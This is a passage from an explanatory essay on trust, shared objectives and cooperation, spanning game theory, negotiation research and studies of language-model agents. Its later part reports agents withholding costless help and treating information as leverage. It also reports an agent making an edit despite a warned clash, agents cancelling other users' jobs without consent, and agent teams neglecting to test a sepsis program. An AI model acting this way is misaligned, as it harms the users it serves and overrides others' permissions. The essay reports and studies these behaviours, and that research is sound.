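If the chance that the other agent is friendly is *t*, and *t* is below 1/2, the concession works when *s* is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Some value of *s* meets this condition as long as *t* is above 0, which is why Kydd concluded that friendly states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low, so agents that badly need reassurance have to judge the size of the concession very precisely. With *t* at 1/3, *s* can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2, but with *t* at 0.1 it has to be between 0.2 and 0.25.

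Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them students, play the game for money. As Kydd's theory predicts, friendly pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes. Friendly players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so larger concessions were better evidence of friendliness. But when players had only a 1/3 chance of meeting a friendly partner, friendly pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes, which is much more often than the theory suggests.

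### Talk when the speaker's bias is unknown

Ben may also have to decide whether to believe Ann without knowing if she is biased, whereas the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the sender's bias. Suppose a project needs either £20 or £80. Ann knows which, but Ben thinks the two are equally likely. There is an even chance that she wants what Ben wants and tells him the truth. Otherwise she wants him to spend as much as possible and always says £80.

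If Ann says £20, Ben can believe her. If she says £80, the probability that this is true is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. To minimise his average squared error, he spends 2/3 × £80 + 1/3 × £20, which is £60. So even when Ann is honest, she can't persuade him to spend the £80 they would both want, because he doesn't know that they share an objective.

John Morgan and Phillip Stocken found a similar pattern in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (2003), which models investors who are unsure of a stock analyst's motives. Honest analysts can sometimes make investors believe bad news, but they can never make good news fully credible.

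Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász showed in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (2008) that requiring someone like Ann to reveal her bias can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the right amount could be anything from £0 to £100, and Ann is equally likely to want Ben to spend £25 too much or £25 too little. If Ben knows which, Ann can't tell him anything useful, and his typical error is £28.90, as before.

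If Ben doesn't know the direction of Ann's bias, she can usefully say "low" or "high", and he then spends £31.25 or £68.75. She says "high" if the right amount is above £25 when she wants him to overspend, but only if it is above £75 when she wants him to underspend. Because she might want either, Ben discounts "high" less than he would if he knew she wanted him to overspend. His typical error falls to about £22, and Ann does better too.

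How others respond to a statement can also make it credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which businesses make expensive changes when they expect two countries to cooperate. If these changes are expensive enough, leaders who want to cooperate can prove it just by saying so.

### Training with uncertain partners

Developers can also train an agent in conditions that reward it for working out what its partners want. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) describes an early attempt. At the start of each training game, Baker put the agents into random groups whose members shared their rewards in random proportions. Each agent received a noisy reading of these proportions and a measure of how noisy it was. Since agents couldn't be sure who shared their rewards, they benefited from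 judging others partly by what they did.

Baker then tested the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which nobody shared rewards. Agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. Those trained with random sharing cooperated with each other and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The agents never learned to reciprocate when Baker removed uncertainty about the sharing by using training games in which teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew it.

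Older theoretical work gave reason to expect uncertainty to help. As Baker notes, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players will often cooperate if they think the other player might prefer cooperation.

Baker's agents also learned to form teams. In one game, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each, while an agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2. Selfish agents formed no teams, but agents that had trained with random sharing formed pairs that usually lasted for the rest of the game. In a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had teamed up against it.

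The method was slow. In the survival game, 1,000 training steps took about 3.8 million games, and the agents still did worse than agents trained in fixed teams. Baker's main experiments also did not include partners that wanted others to do badly, so the agents might not have recognised one. When Baker later added such partners, agents learned to track reputations much more reliably.

These agents were neural networks that learned each game from scratch. Today's language models are trained on a lot of text about trust and betrayal before they play any game, so they may need this kind of training less or respond to it differently. In more recent work by Mohamed and colleagues, agents also learn to cooperate through concern for others, but the researchers choose the kind of concern in advance, whereas Baker varied it at random from game to game.

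### Inspecting code and training

AI agents might also be able to examine each other's code, which would reduce the guesswork. But even two copies of one program may have only parallel objectives, so identical code wouldn't prove that they share objectives.

Reading an objective from a large neural network is also very hard, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Training records show what the developers rewarded, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same rewards in training. This is the same problem as with the patient rival, though here it can arise without any deception. An agent would also need some assurance that the program it inspected is the one it will deal with.

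## What happens when beliefs about others' objectives are wrong

No matter how carefully an agent studies its partners, it will sometimes distrust one that shares its objectives or trust one whose objectives conflict with its own. These mistakes usually differ in how much harm they do and in how likely the agent is to discover them.

### What each mistake costs

In the earlier stag hunt with selfish hunters (λ = 0), Ben may be either a friend, who will hunt stag with Ann, or a rival, who hunts hare whatever she does. The table shows what Ann gets if she hunts stag when she believes Ben is a friend and hare otherwise.

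| | Ann believes Ben is a friend | Ann believes Ben is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is a friend | 4 | 3 (needless suspicion) |
| Ben is a rival | 0 (misplaced trust) | 3 |

At λ = 0, even friends don't strictly share an objective, but both like the successful stag hunt best, and the results in the table require only that.

If Ann wrongly suspects Ben, she gets 3 instead of 4, but if she wrongly trusts him, she gets nothing instead of 3. The break-even probability is therefore 3/4, where a one-in-four chance of losing 3 by trusting him balances a three-in-four chance of losing 1 by suspecting him.

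At λ = 1, the loss from needless suspicion is 5, while the loss from misplaced trust is still 3. So an agent that cares a lot about its partner loses more by suspecting a friend than by trusting a rival, provided it cares about the rival's payoff too.

The table also omits the effect of Ann's mistake on Ben. If he trusts her and waits for the stag while she hunts hare, he gets 0 instead of 4. He then loses four times as much from her suspicion as she does, and he has a good reason to distrust her next time.

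As in the rowing boat, Ann and Ben can fail even when each knows that the other is a friend, if each thinks that the other takes them for a rival. Both then hunt hare and get 3, just as they would if they distrusted each other, and each sees the other do what they predicted. Ann already knows that Ben is a friend, so more evidence of that wouldn't help her, and she needs to learn instead that he trusts her.

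### Negotiators who miss what they agree on

Suppose Ann is hiring Ben and both want him to start in June. They disagree about pay, so each assumes the other also disagrees about the date and wants September. They compromise on mid-July, which both like less than June. Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, calls this kind of false belief an incompatibility error.

Psychologists have found this error in many experiments. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most people began a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. *To Err is Human* (Drake, 1995) describes an experiment in which 180 participants played the buyer or seller of a car and had to agree on financing, delivery date, colour and tax, with five possible settlements for each. Two of these issues mattered more to one side and two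 mattered more to the other, so both could gain by trading. At the start, after five minutes and at the end, participants estimated what each settlement was worth to the other side.

Nearly all the negotiators Thompson and Hastie studied assumed that every issue mattered as much to the other side as it did to them, so they did not see the possible trades. Those who discovered the difference in priorities in the first few minutes earned more than those who discovered it later. A substantial number also failed to notice interests that were fully compatible, and settled for less than both sides could have had. Negotiators who overlooked possible trades were not especially likely to make this second mistake.

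*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Negotiators failed to notice a compatible interest about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they agreed on an outcome that was worse for both than one they could easily have chosen. Some pairs therefore reached the right outcome without realising that they agreed, perhaps because each thought the other had given way. Others settled for the worse outcome even though they knew their interests were compatible, so wrong beliefs don't explain every failure.

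The same thing happens outside the laboratory. *Most Common Pie-Expanding Errors*, an extract from the textbook *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, mentions a strike at Dow Chemical in which the union and management preferred the same wage increase. It also notes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to restrain Cuba and limit China's role, but the Americans didn't know the Soviets shared these goals.

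Paying closer attention doesn't reliably help. In Thompson's 1995 experiments, neutral observers of a negotiation were more likely to notice compatible interests than the negotiators were. Accountability for their judgements made neutral observers more accurate, but it made observers who sided with one party less accurate. Friendship doesn't always help either. In *Relationships, goal incompatibility, and communal orientation relationships in negotiations*, friends made the most of their joint interests when they saw the task as solving a problem and had similar attitudes to looking after each other's needs. When those attitudes differed, friends were much worse at finding the issues they agreed on.

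A wrong belief at the start of a negotiation does little harm if the negotiator drops it quickly. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found that people's biases before a negotiation didn't predict their performance, but biases that emerged in the first five minutes did.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents from two families of models conducted 160 negotiations over five issues, on one of which both sides wanted the same outcome. The agents reached a deal 96 per cent of the time, but 77 per cent of the deals missed the best outcome on that issue, compared with 75 per cent for deals picked at random from those acceptable to both sides. Agents told to be truthful about their priorities wasted nearly as much of the available value as agents allowed to mislead, so deception wasn't the main cause.

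Afterwards, Li and colleagues gave a model the transcripts and asked what one of the negotiators wanted, varying only the payoffs assigned to the model itself. It identified the negotiator's top priority 67 per cent of the time when its own payoffs matched the negotiator's, and 52 per cent of the time when they were reversed. This projection did not make shared interests easier to find. The model recognised the issue on which the two sides agreed only about 35 per cent of the time in either case. It seems to have projected how much each issue mattered rather than which outcome the other side preferred. Someone who assumes that others share her priorities but want the opposite outcome on each issue will see conflict even where the two sides agree.

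The model was better at judging what the other side believed about its priorities. When asked what the other side thought the model's top priority was, it matched the other side's answer 73 per cent of the time, although that answer was correct only 51 per cent of the time. An agent that can tell when its partner has misread its priorities is in a good position to correct the mistake. One model answered all these questions, so other models may do better or worse.

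### Why needless suspicion lasts

Unlike negotiators, who have to talk to each other, an agent that avoids a partner altogether may never learn that its belief about that partner was wrong. In the earlier example, Ann gets 2 by keeping her tool. Giving it to Ben gets her 3 if he shares her objective and nothing if he doesn't. Suppose he does share it, but she thinks the chance is only one half. Giving him the tool is then worth 1.5 to her on average, so she keeps it. She never sees what Ben would have done with the tool, so nothing contradicts her belief.

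Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called such situations self-confirming equilibria in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player does what is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything it observes, but they can still be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because it would require Ann's choice to be best given what Ben would actually do with the tool, and keeping it isn't.

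Ann could lend Ben the tool once to find out. This costs her 0.5 on average, and if he turns out to share her objective, she gains 1 in every later round. With δ as the weight she gives the next round relative to this one, the test is worthwhile if

0.5 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.5, which gives δ ≥ 0.5.

If she thought Ben had only a 10 per cent chance of sharing her objective, she would lose 1.7 on average by testing him, and δ would have to be at least 0.94 for the test to be worthwhile. So the more she underestimates that chance, the less likely she is to discover her mistake. The calculation also assumes that one loan would show whether Ben shares her objective, which it wouldn't if he might be a patient rival.

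People often face this kind of one-sided evidence. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning showed participants short videos of people who could either share a sum of money with someone who had trusted them or keep it all. About 80 per cent of the people in the videos were trustworthy, but participants expected only about half to be. Some participants then learned how everyone in the videos had behaved, including the people they had chosen not to trust. They became less cynical than participants who learned only about the people they had trusted or received no feedback.

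For example, suppose that 80 out of 100 strangers are trustworthy and Ann trusts 50 of them. If she chooses at random, 40 repay her trust and 10 betray it. She never learns how the other 50 would have behaved. If she assumes that all of them would have betrayed her, she concludes that only 40 per cent of strangers are trustworthy.

In *Do People Trust Too Much or Too Little?* (2009), Fetchenhauer and Dunning found that many people handed over money even though their own pessimistic estimates of others' trustworthiness made it a bad bet. This partly protects people from their cynicism, but a program that acted strictly on its estimates would not have that protection.

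Suspicious people can also produce evidence that seems to prove them right. Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski argued in 1970 that competitive people expect everyone else to be competitive and treat them accordingly. Cooperative partners then start competing in self-defence, much as states do in Jervis's spirals. In negotiations, people who assume their interests are opposed see little point in asking what the other side wants. Drake cites research in which negotiators spent less than 10 per cent of their time exchanging information about their interests, although joint outcomes improved when even one side did so.

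Telling people what others think can help. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). About 87 per cent supported women's right to work outside the home, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others in their session agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, and 32 per cent of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

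### How rivals exploit misplaced trust

Misplaced trust is usually easier to discover than misplaced suspicion, because Ann notices when she comes home with nothing. If she trusts a rival in the stag hunt, she loses 3 once and can hunt hare from then on, whereas she loses 1 every day if she never tries hunting with a friend. The losses are equal after three days, and after that she loses more through suspicion.

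This comparison assumes that the rival doesn't try to deceive Ann. In Skyrms's stag hunt he has no reason to, because he gets his hare either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 4 if his partner trusts him and 1 if she doesn't, so he gains 3 by seeming trustworthy. If he is as patient as the rival who returned borrowed tools, Ann may eventually lose much more than she would have in the first round.

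Trust can also attract people who want to abuse it. Suppose Ann lends tools to strangers who seem to share her objective, and rivals can pretend to share it with no effort. Ann benefits on average as long as more than two-thirds of the strangers really do share her objective. But rivals can get tools by pretending, so more of them will turn up, possibly until the share of sincere strangers falls to two-thirds. At that point Ann gains nothing on average by lending, even though most of the strangers share her objective.

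Investment fraud often relies on victims wrongly believing that the fraudster shares their objectives. In affinity fraud, the fraudster approaches members of a church, club or ethnic group to which he belongs or pretends to belong. Bernard Madoff, for example, found many of his victims among Jewish charities and members of his country clubs. He had a lot in common with them, which gave them reason to think he shared their concerns, but he was defrauding them.

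An agent with no false beliefs can also be exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, an agent with λ above 1/3 should cooperate whatever its partner does. If Ann's λ is 1 and Ben's is 0, he gets 4 and she gets nothing in every round. She may know that he is selfish, but she still prefers a total of 4 to the total of 2 they would get if she defected too. To protect herself, she would have to make her concern for Ben depend on how he treats her.

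### When a small doubt supports cooperation

Doubt about a partner's objective can also help selfish players cooperate. Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. If both are certain that the other is selfish and rational, neither cooperates in the last round. Cooperating in the round before then gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect throughout.

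David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little uncertainty can prevent this. Suppose Ben is selfish, but Ann thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a reciprocator, someone who cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's previous move. Ben knows she thinks this.

Ann can cooperate until Ben defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If Ben is selfish, this costs her at most 1, because she gets 0 instead of 1 in the round in which he first defects. If he is a reciprocator, she gets 3 in every round. Over *n* rounds, her average total is at least

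0.01 × 3*n* + 0.99 × (*n* − 1).

If she always defects, she gets 4 from a reciprocator in the first round and 1 in each later round. She gets 1 in every round from a selfish Ben who also always defects. Her average total is *n* + 0.03. So cooperating first is better when there are more than 51 rounds, even if she expects a selfish Ben never to cooperate.

But a selfish Ben now has a good reason to imitate a reciprocator. Once he defects without provocation, Ann knows he is selfish, and both defect from then on. He gets 4 once and then 1 per round, whereas he can get 3 per round by continuing to cooperate. Imitating a reciprocator stops being worthwhile only near the end.

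The end of the game is easiest to follow if Ann thinks there is a higher probability *p* that Ben is a reciprocator. With two rounds left, a selfish Ben defects, because Ann will defect in the last round whatever he does. If she cooperates with two rounds left, she gives up 1, but if Ben is a reciprocator, he will cooperate in the last round and she will get 4 instead of 1. She should cooperate if 3*p* is at least 1, so the threshold is 1/3, as it was for λ. One round earlier, a selfish Ben can get 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 by defecting at once or 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 by waiting, so he waits. If *p* is at least 1/3, they can therefore cooperate fully until the last two rounds.

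At lower probabilities, cooperation breaks down earlier. But Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the probability and not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in nearly every round.

James Andreoni and John Miller tested the idea in 1993 with ten-round games. People cooperated more when they knew there was a 50 per cent chance that their partner was a computer programmed to reciprocate. That probability is much higher than the theory requires, although ten rounds is a short game.

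The result depends on what the players are unsure about. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a 1 per cent chance that Ben is a reciprocator can create cooperation, but Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that other small doubts can lead to almost any outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. For instance, Ben might build a reputation for cooperating only if Ann lets him defect every third round. She would average 2 per round, more than the 1 she gets if both always defect. In the stag hunt, a 1 per cent chance that Ben is committed to hare can destroy cooperation.

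Ben must also know that Ann is unsure whether he is selfish. If he wrongly believes she is certain he is, he thinks he has no reputation to protect and defects in the first round.

### Agents that start from different beliefs

Game theorists usually give players a common prior so that they know about each other's doubts. The post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that AI systems deployed by separate developers can't be expected to share one. Many priors about another agent's aims are reasonable, and observation often does little to narrow them down. In a neural network, the prior may also be a complicated by-product of training that no developer chose.

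Different priors can keep friends from cooperating even when both reason correctly from the same evidence. A friend is three times as likely as a rival to return a borrowed tool. Ben returns one and assumes that Ann started out thinking he was equally likely to be a friend or a rival. By his calculation she is now 75 per cent confident that he is a friend, which is enough for her to hunt stag at λ = 0, so he hunts stag too. But if she actually started at 10 per cent, she is now only 25 per cent confident and hunts hare. She would need to see two more tools returned to reach 75 per cent. Ben gets nothing and may well decide that Ann is the rival.

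The post's example is a threat. Suppose Ben demands something worth 20 to Ann and threatens to do her 50 worth of damage if she refuses. He may have committed himself to carrying out the threat, or he may be bluffing. Ann gives in if she thinks he is more than 40% likely to be committed. A committed Ben makes the threat only if he expects her to give in, because carrying it out is the worst outcome for him too.

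| Ann's estimate that Ben is committed | What Ben thinks her estimate is | What a committed Ben does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Threatens, and Ann gives in |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Makes no threat |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Makes no threat |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Threatens, Ann refuses, and he carries it out |

Ben carries out the threat only when he overestimates how seriously Ann will take it. If both use the same prior, and know that they do, this can't happen.

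Agents may also misjudge what other agents consider fair. In another of the post's examples, two agents, Ann and Ben, meet repeatedly, and one has to give way each time. When Ann gives way, she loses 1.5 and Ben gains 2. When Ben gives way, he loses 1 and she gains 5. If they take turns, Ann averages 1.75 and Ben 0.5. If they insist on equal payoffs, Ann has to give way twelve times for every seven times that Ben does, and each averages about 0.9. Suppose one developer builds an agent that enforces turn-taking and another builds one that enforces equal payoffs. Each agent may then punish the other for following the arrangement that the other's developer considers fair.

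The post suggests that developers could coordinate before deploying their agents. In the most ambitious version, they would design the agents to form identical beliefs from the same public information. A commenter objected that developers who could agree to this might as well deploy a single agent. But the post also proposes a more modest version, in which developers share a method for setting priors only in high-stakes encounters. This seems more realistic, since competing companies could agree on how to handle threats without merging their products.

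The developers couldn't just average the agents' reported estimates, because Ann would gain by claiming to think that Ben was bluffing. The post proposes that they instead agree on a rule that scores possible estimates by how well they fit data both agents have seen. A rule that sets the common estimate at 0.3 protects Ann from the threat, while one that sets it at 0.6 makes her pay. The developers would therefore prefer opposite rules, even though both want to avoid Ben carrying out his threat.

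A common prior also doesn't prevent every conflict. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the costs of war. One of his answers was that each state has private information about its willingness to fight and a reason to misrepresent it.

Suppose Ann and Ben dispute a prize worth 100 and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost Ann 10. It would cost Ben 10 if he is determined and 40 if he is reluctant. Both know that these are equally likely, but only Ben knows which is true. Ann makes one final offer. Ben accepts if it is at least what he expects from a fight, which is 50 − 10 = 40 if he is determined and 50 − 40 = 10 if he is reluctant.

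If Ann offers 40, she keeps 60 for certain. If she offers 10, she keeps 90 when Ben is reluctant and gets an average of 40 from a fight when he is determined, for an overall average of 65. She therefore offers 10, and they fight half the time. A determined Ben would like to warn her, but she would not believe him because a reluctant Ben would say the same thing.

If Ann and Ben wanted the prize for the same purpose and both knew it, they would have no reason to fight, because it wouldn't matter who held it. But if each believed the other was a rival, they could fight over a prize that both would have used in the same way.

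## What language-model agents do with shared or similar goals

Researchers can write the same goal into the instructions of ten language-model agents and watch how the agents treat each other, whereas they can't give two people exactly the same objective. But an agent may not adopt a goal just because it is in its instructions, which complicates most of the results.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

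In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built an office game for ten copies of one model. A hundred pieces of information, such as a department's budget, are spread among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory shows which agents hold each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. Every agent is instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate.

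The agent that submits a task earns the revenue, so sending information does not affect the sender's earnings. A selfish agent (λ = 0) would be indifferent about helping, and an agent with any λ above 0 should help. Helping also carries no risk, unlike hunting the stag in a stag hunt. If every agent requests what it needs, sends what others request and submits immediately, each finishes two tasks every two rounds, or about 200 for the group over 20 rounds. A program that followed this rule finished 204.

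The eight models managed between 6 and 79 per cent of that. To test whether the models were unable or unwilling to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made every useful request, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit tasks. A model that does badly in the first version but well in the second seems able to do the work but unwilling to share.

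| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. The agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39 per cent of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote anything like this. When Yadav and colleagues gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3's output almost tripled.

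The test doesn't separate the two causes as cleanly for other models. o3-mini did far worse when the system made its requests than when it made them itself, and it is hard to see why automating requests would make an agent less willing to help. Its notes almost never mentioned withholding. In the automated version, it also failed to submit about 40 per cent of the tasks for which it held every piece, which only reduced its own revenue. The volume of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. GPT-5-mini looks unwilling in the table, but its output doubled when the instructions spelled out the rule of requesting, sending and submitting. If it had understood the goal and rejected it, more detailed instructions for the same goal shouldn't have helped so much. It may have thought that trading information was a good way to raise revenue.

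Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between a model's general ability and its score, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one. All eight date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The results show that developers can't assume that agents given the same instruction share an objective. They don't refute the view that shared objectives are enough for cooperation, because an agent that understood the game and gave any weight to its partners' revenue would have sent the information.

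### Pairs that do worse than one agent

Some agents seem to share a goal and still fail. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of a model the same small maze, with about half the squares hidden on each copy's map. Together the maps showed the whole maze, and the copies had to agree on each move. For comparison, the researchers gave both maps to a single agent. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, including many that solved the mazes easily on their own.

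In one failed run, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions with the row first, while the other gave them with the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't apparent at first. Ann and Ben made the same kind of error when they used signal A for different colours.

Stronger models often prevented this by explaining their coordinates in the first message. When o3 was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair got on average 77 per cent of the way to the goal if o3 spoke first and 62 per cent if it spoke second, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that did the rest of the maze without it. The weaker agents could evidently cooperate once they had a settled way to describe the maze.

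Programming requires agents to agree on much more. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assigned two agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on a separate copy, though it could message its partner at any time. The pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

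Messages led to fewer clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines but still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures. In 42 per cent, an agent explained its plan, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. Another 32 per cent involved promises that an agent broke or that its partner couldn't check, and the rest involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that a planned edit would cause a clash, and its partner replied that it would make the edit anyway.

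Like players with a common payoff, these agents had little reason to lie to each other, but they often failed to act on what they heard. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this, though they haven't tested the idea. Because users may try to mislead them, models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to rely on what its partner says about it. If this explanation is right, the agents lacked trust as well as a joint plan.

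The gap has since narrowed. A later report from the project, CooperBench (2026), gives results for GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One agent does both features | 56% |
| Two agents that can fetch each other's code | 51% |
| Two agents with a lead, a task list and shared notes | 61% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. When agents could fetch each other's code, about a third of the pairs handed in identical code, usually because both had kept the same feature and lost the other. The lead helps by combining both agents' work into one version. In a sample of about 50 tasks, passes fell from 31 to 15 without the shared notes and to 20 without the task list. The new tests also used different software from the old ones, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the better model.

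Agents can also fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents choosing between services completed more requests when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. The difference was marked with two of the models, even though agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases.

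### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also do each part of a job well but neglect the job's overall purpose. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if missed. In some runs, a single agent wrote the program. In others, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model and working towards the same goals.

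The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. This would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to give up one goal or compromise on both.

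In a second task, they built a program to recommend news articles from a set in which the most viewed were mostly misinformation. The table shows how much better a single agent did than a team, measured by the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
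| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

A model's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on the other. These figures also cover only the safety goal, which each program could meet only by compromising on cost or views, so a lower score doesn't mean the team did worse overall.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on the supplied patient records, and so less likely to discover that it missed cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points, which fell to 4 after statistical adjustment for whether anyone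 had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a fix.

That is suggestive, but the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the same adjustment accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and a group chat helped with some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

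Like the workers in Dai's imagined company, the coders were copies with the same goals, but they often behaved as if each only wanted to finish its own part. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that ignores its instructions can do harm. But dividing up the work can then turn a shared objective into something closer to parallel objectives, even if nobody intends it.

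### Agents that serve different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams of agents with no common goal. Each agent served a different user, and the users needed the same limited resource. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one setting, agents working for different researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the value of the best possible plan. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

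The users' interests conflicted because the budget couldn't cover everything, but many agents didn't compete for it at all. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because an agent was setting priorities.

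In another setting, where personal assistants placed a group order, the agents needed better procedures more than closer objectives. One user would make a special request, such as having only a side dish. Someone almost always passed this on to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received the message before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the rule.

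In another setting, four users each wanted a software fix accepted before a deadline. Opus 5 agents got 81 per cent of the best possible value on their own and about 97 per cent when they knew the release manager's order of priority. Each agent still served its own user, so most of the original loss came from not having a common plan.

More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message each other both found timely appointments for urgent patients and rebooked the patients they displaced in 70 per cent of cases. Agents that could only leave notes in shared records did so in 81 per cent.

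The comparison with a coordinator doesn't isolate the effect of having different goals, because a coordinator also sees every request at once and never has to wait for other agents. To measure this effect alone, researchers would need a third group of separate agents that all tried to serve every user.

### Telling a model that its partner has similar goals

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) varied what a model was told about its partner. In the prompt, the model is one of many running on a platform, each with a balance of credits. In each round, it chooses between two packages of work, which pay different amounts to it and to another model. Each model then pays 10 credits for its computing, and any model whose balance falls below zero is shut down permanently. Models can spend spare credits on whatever goals they like.

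In one choice, the model picks between 40 credits for its partner and a varying number for itself. If it is indifferent when its own offer is also 40, it counts the partner's credits equally with its own, so its λ is 1. If it is indifferent at 10, its λ is 1/4.

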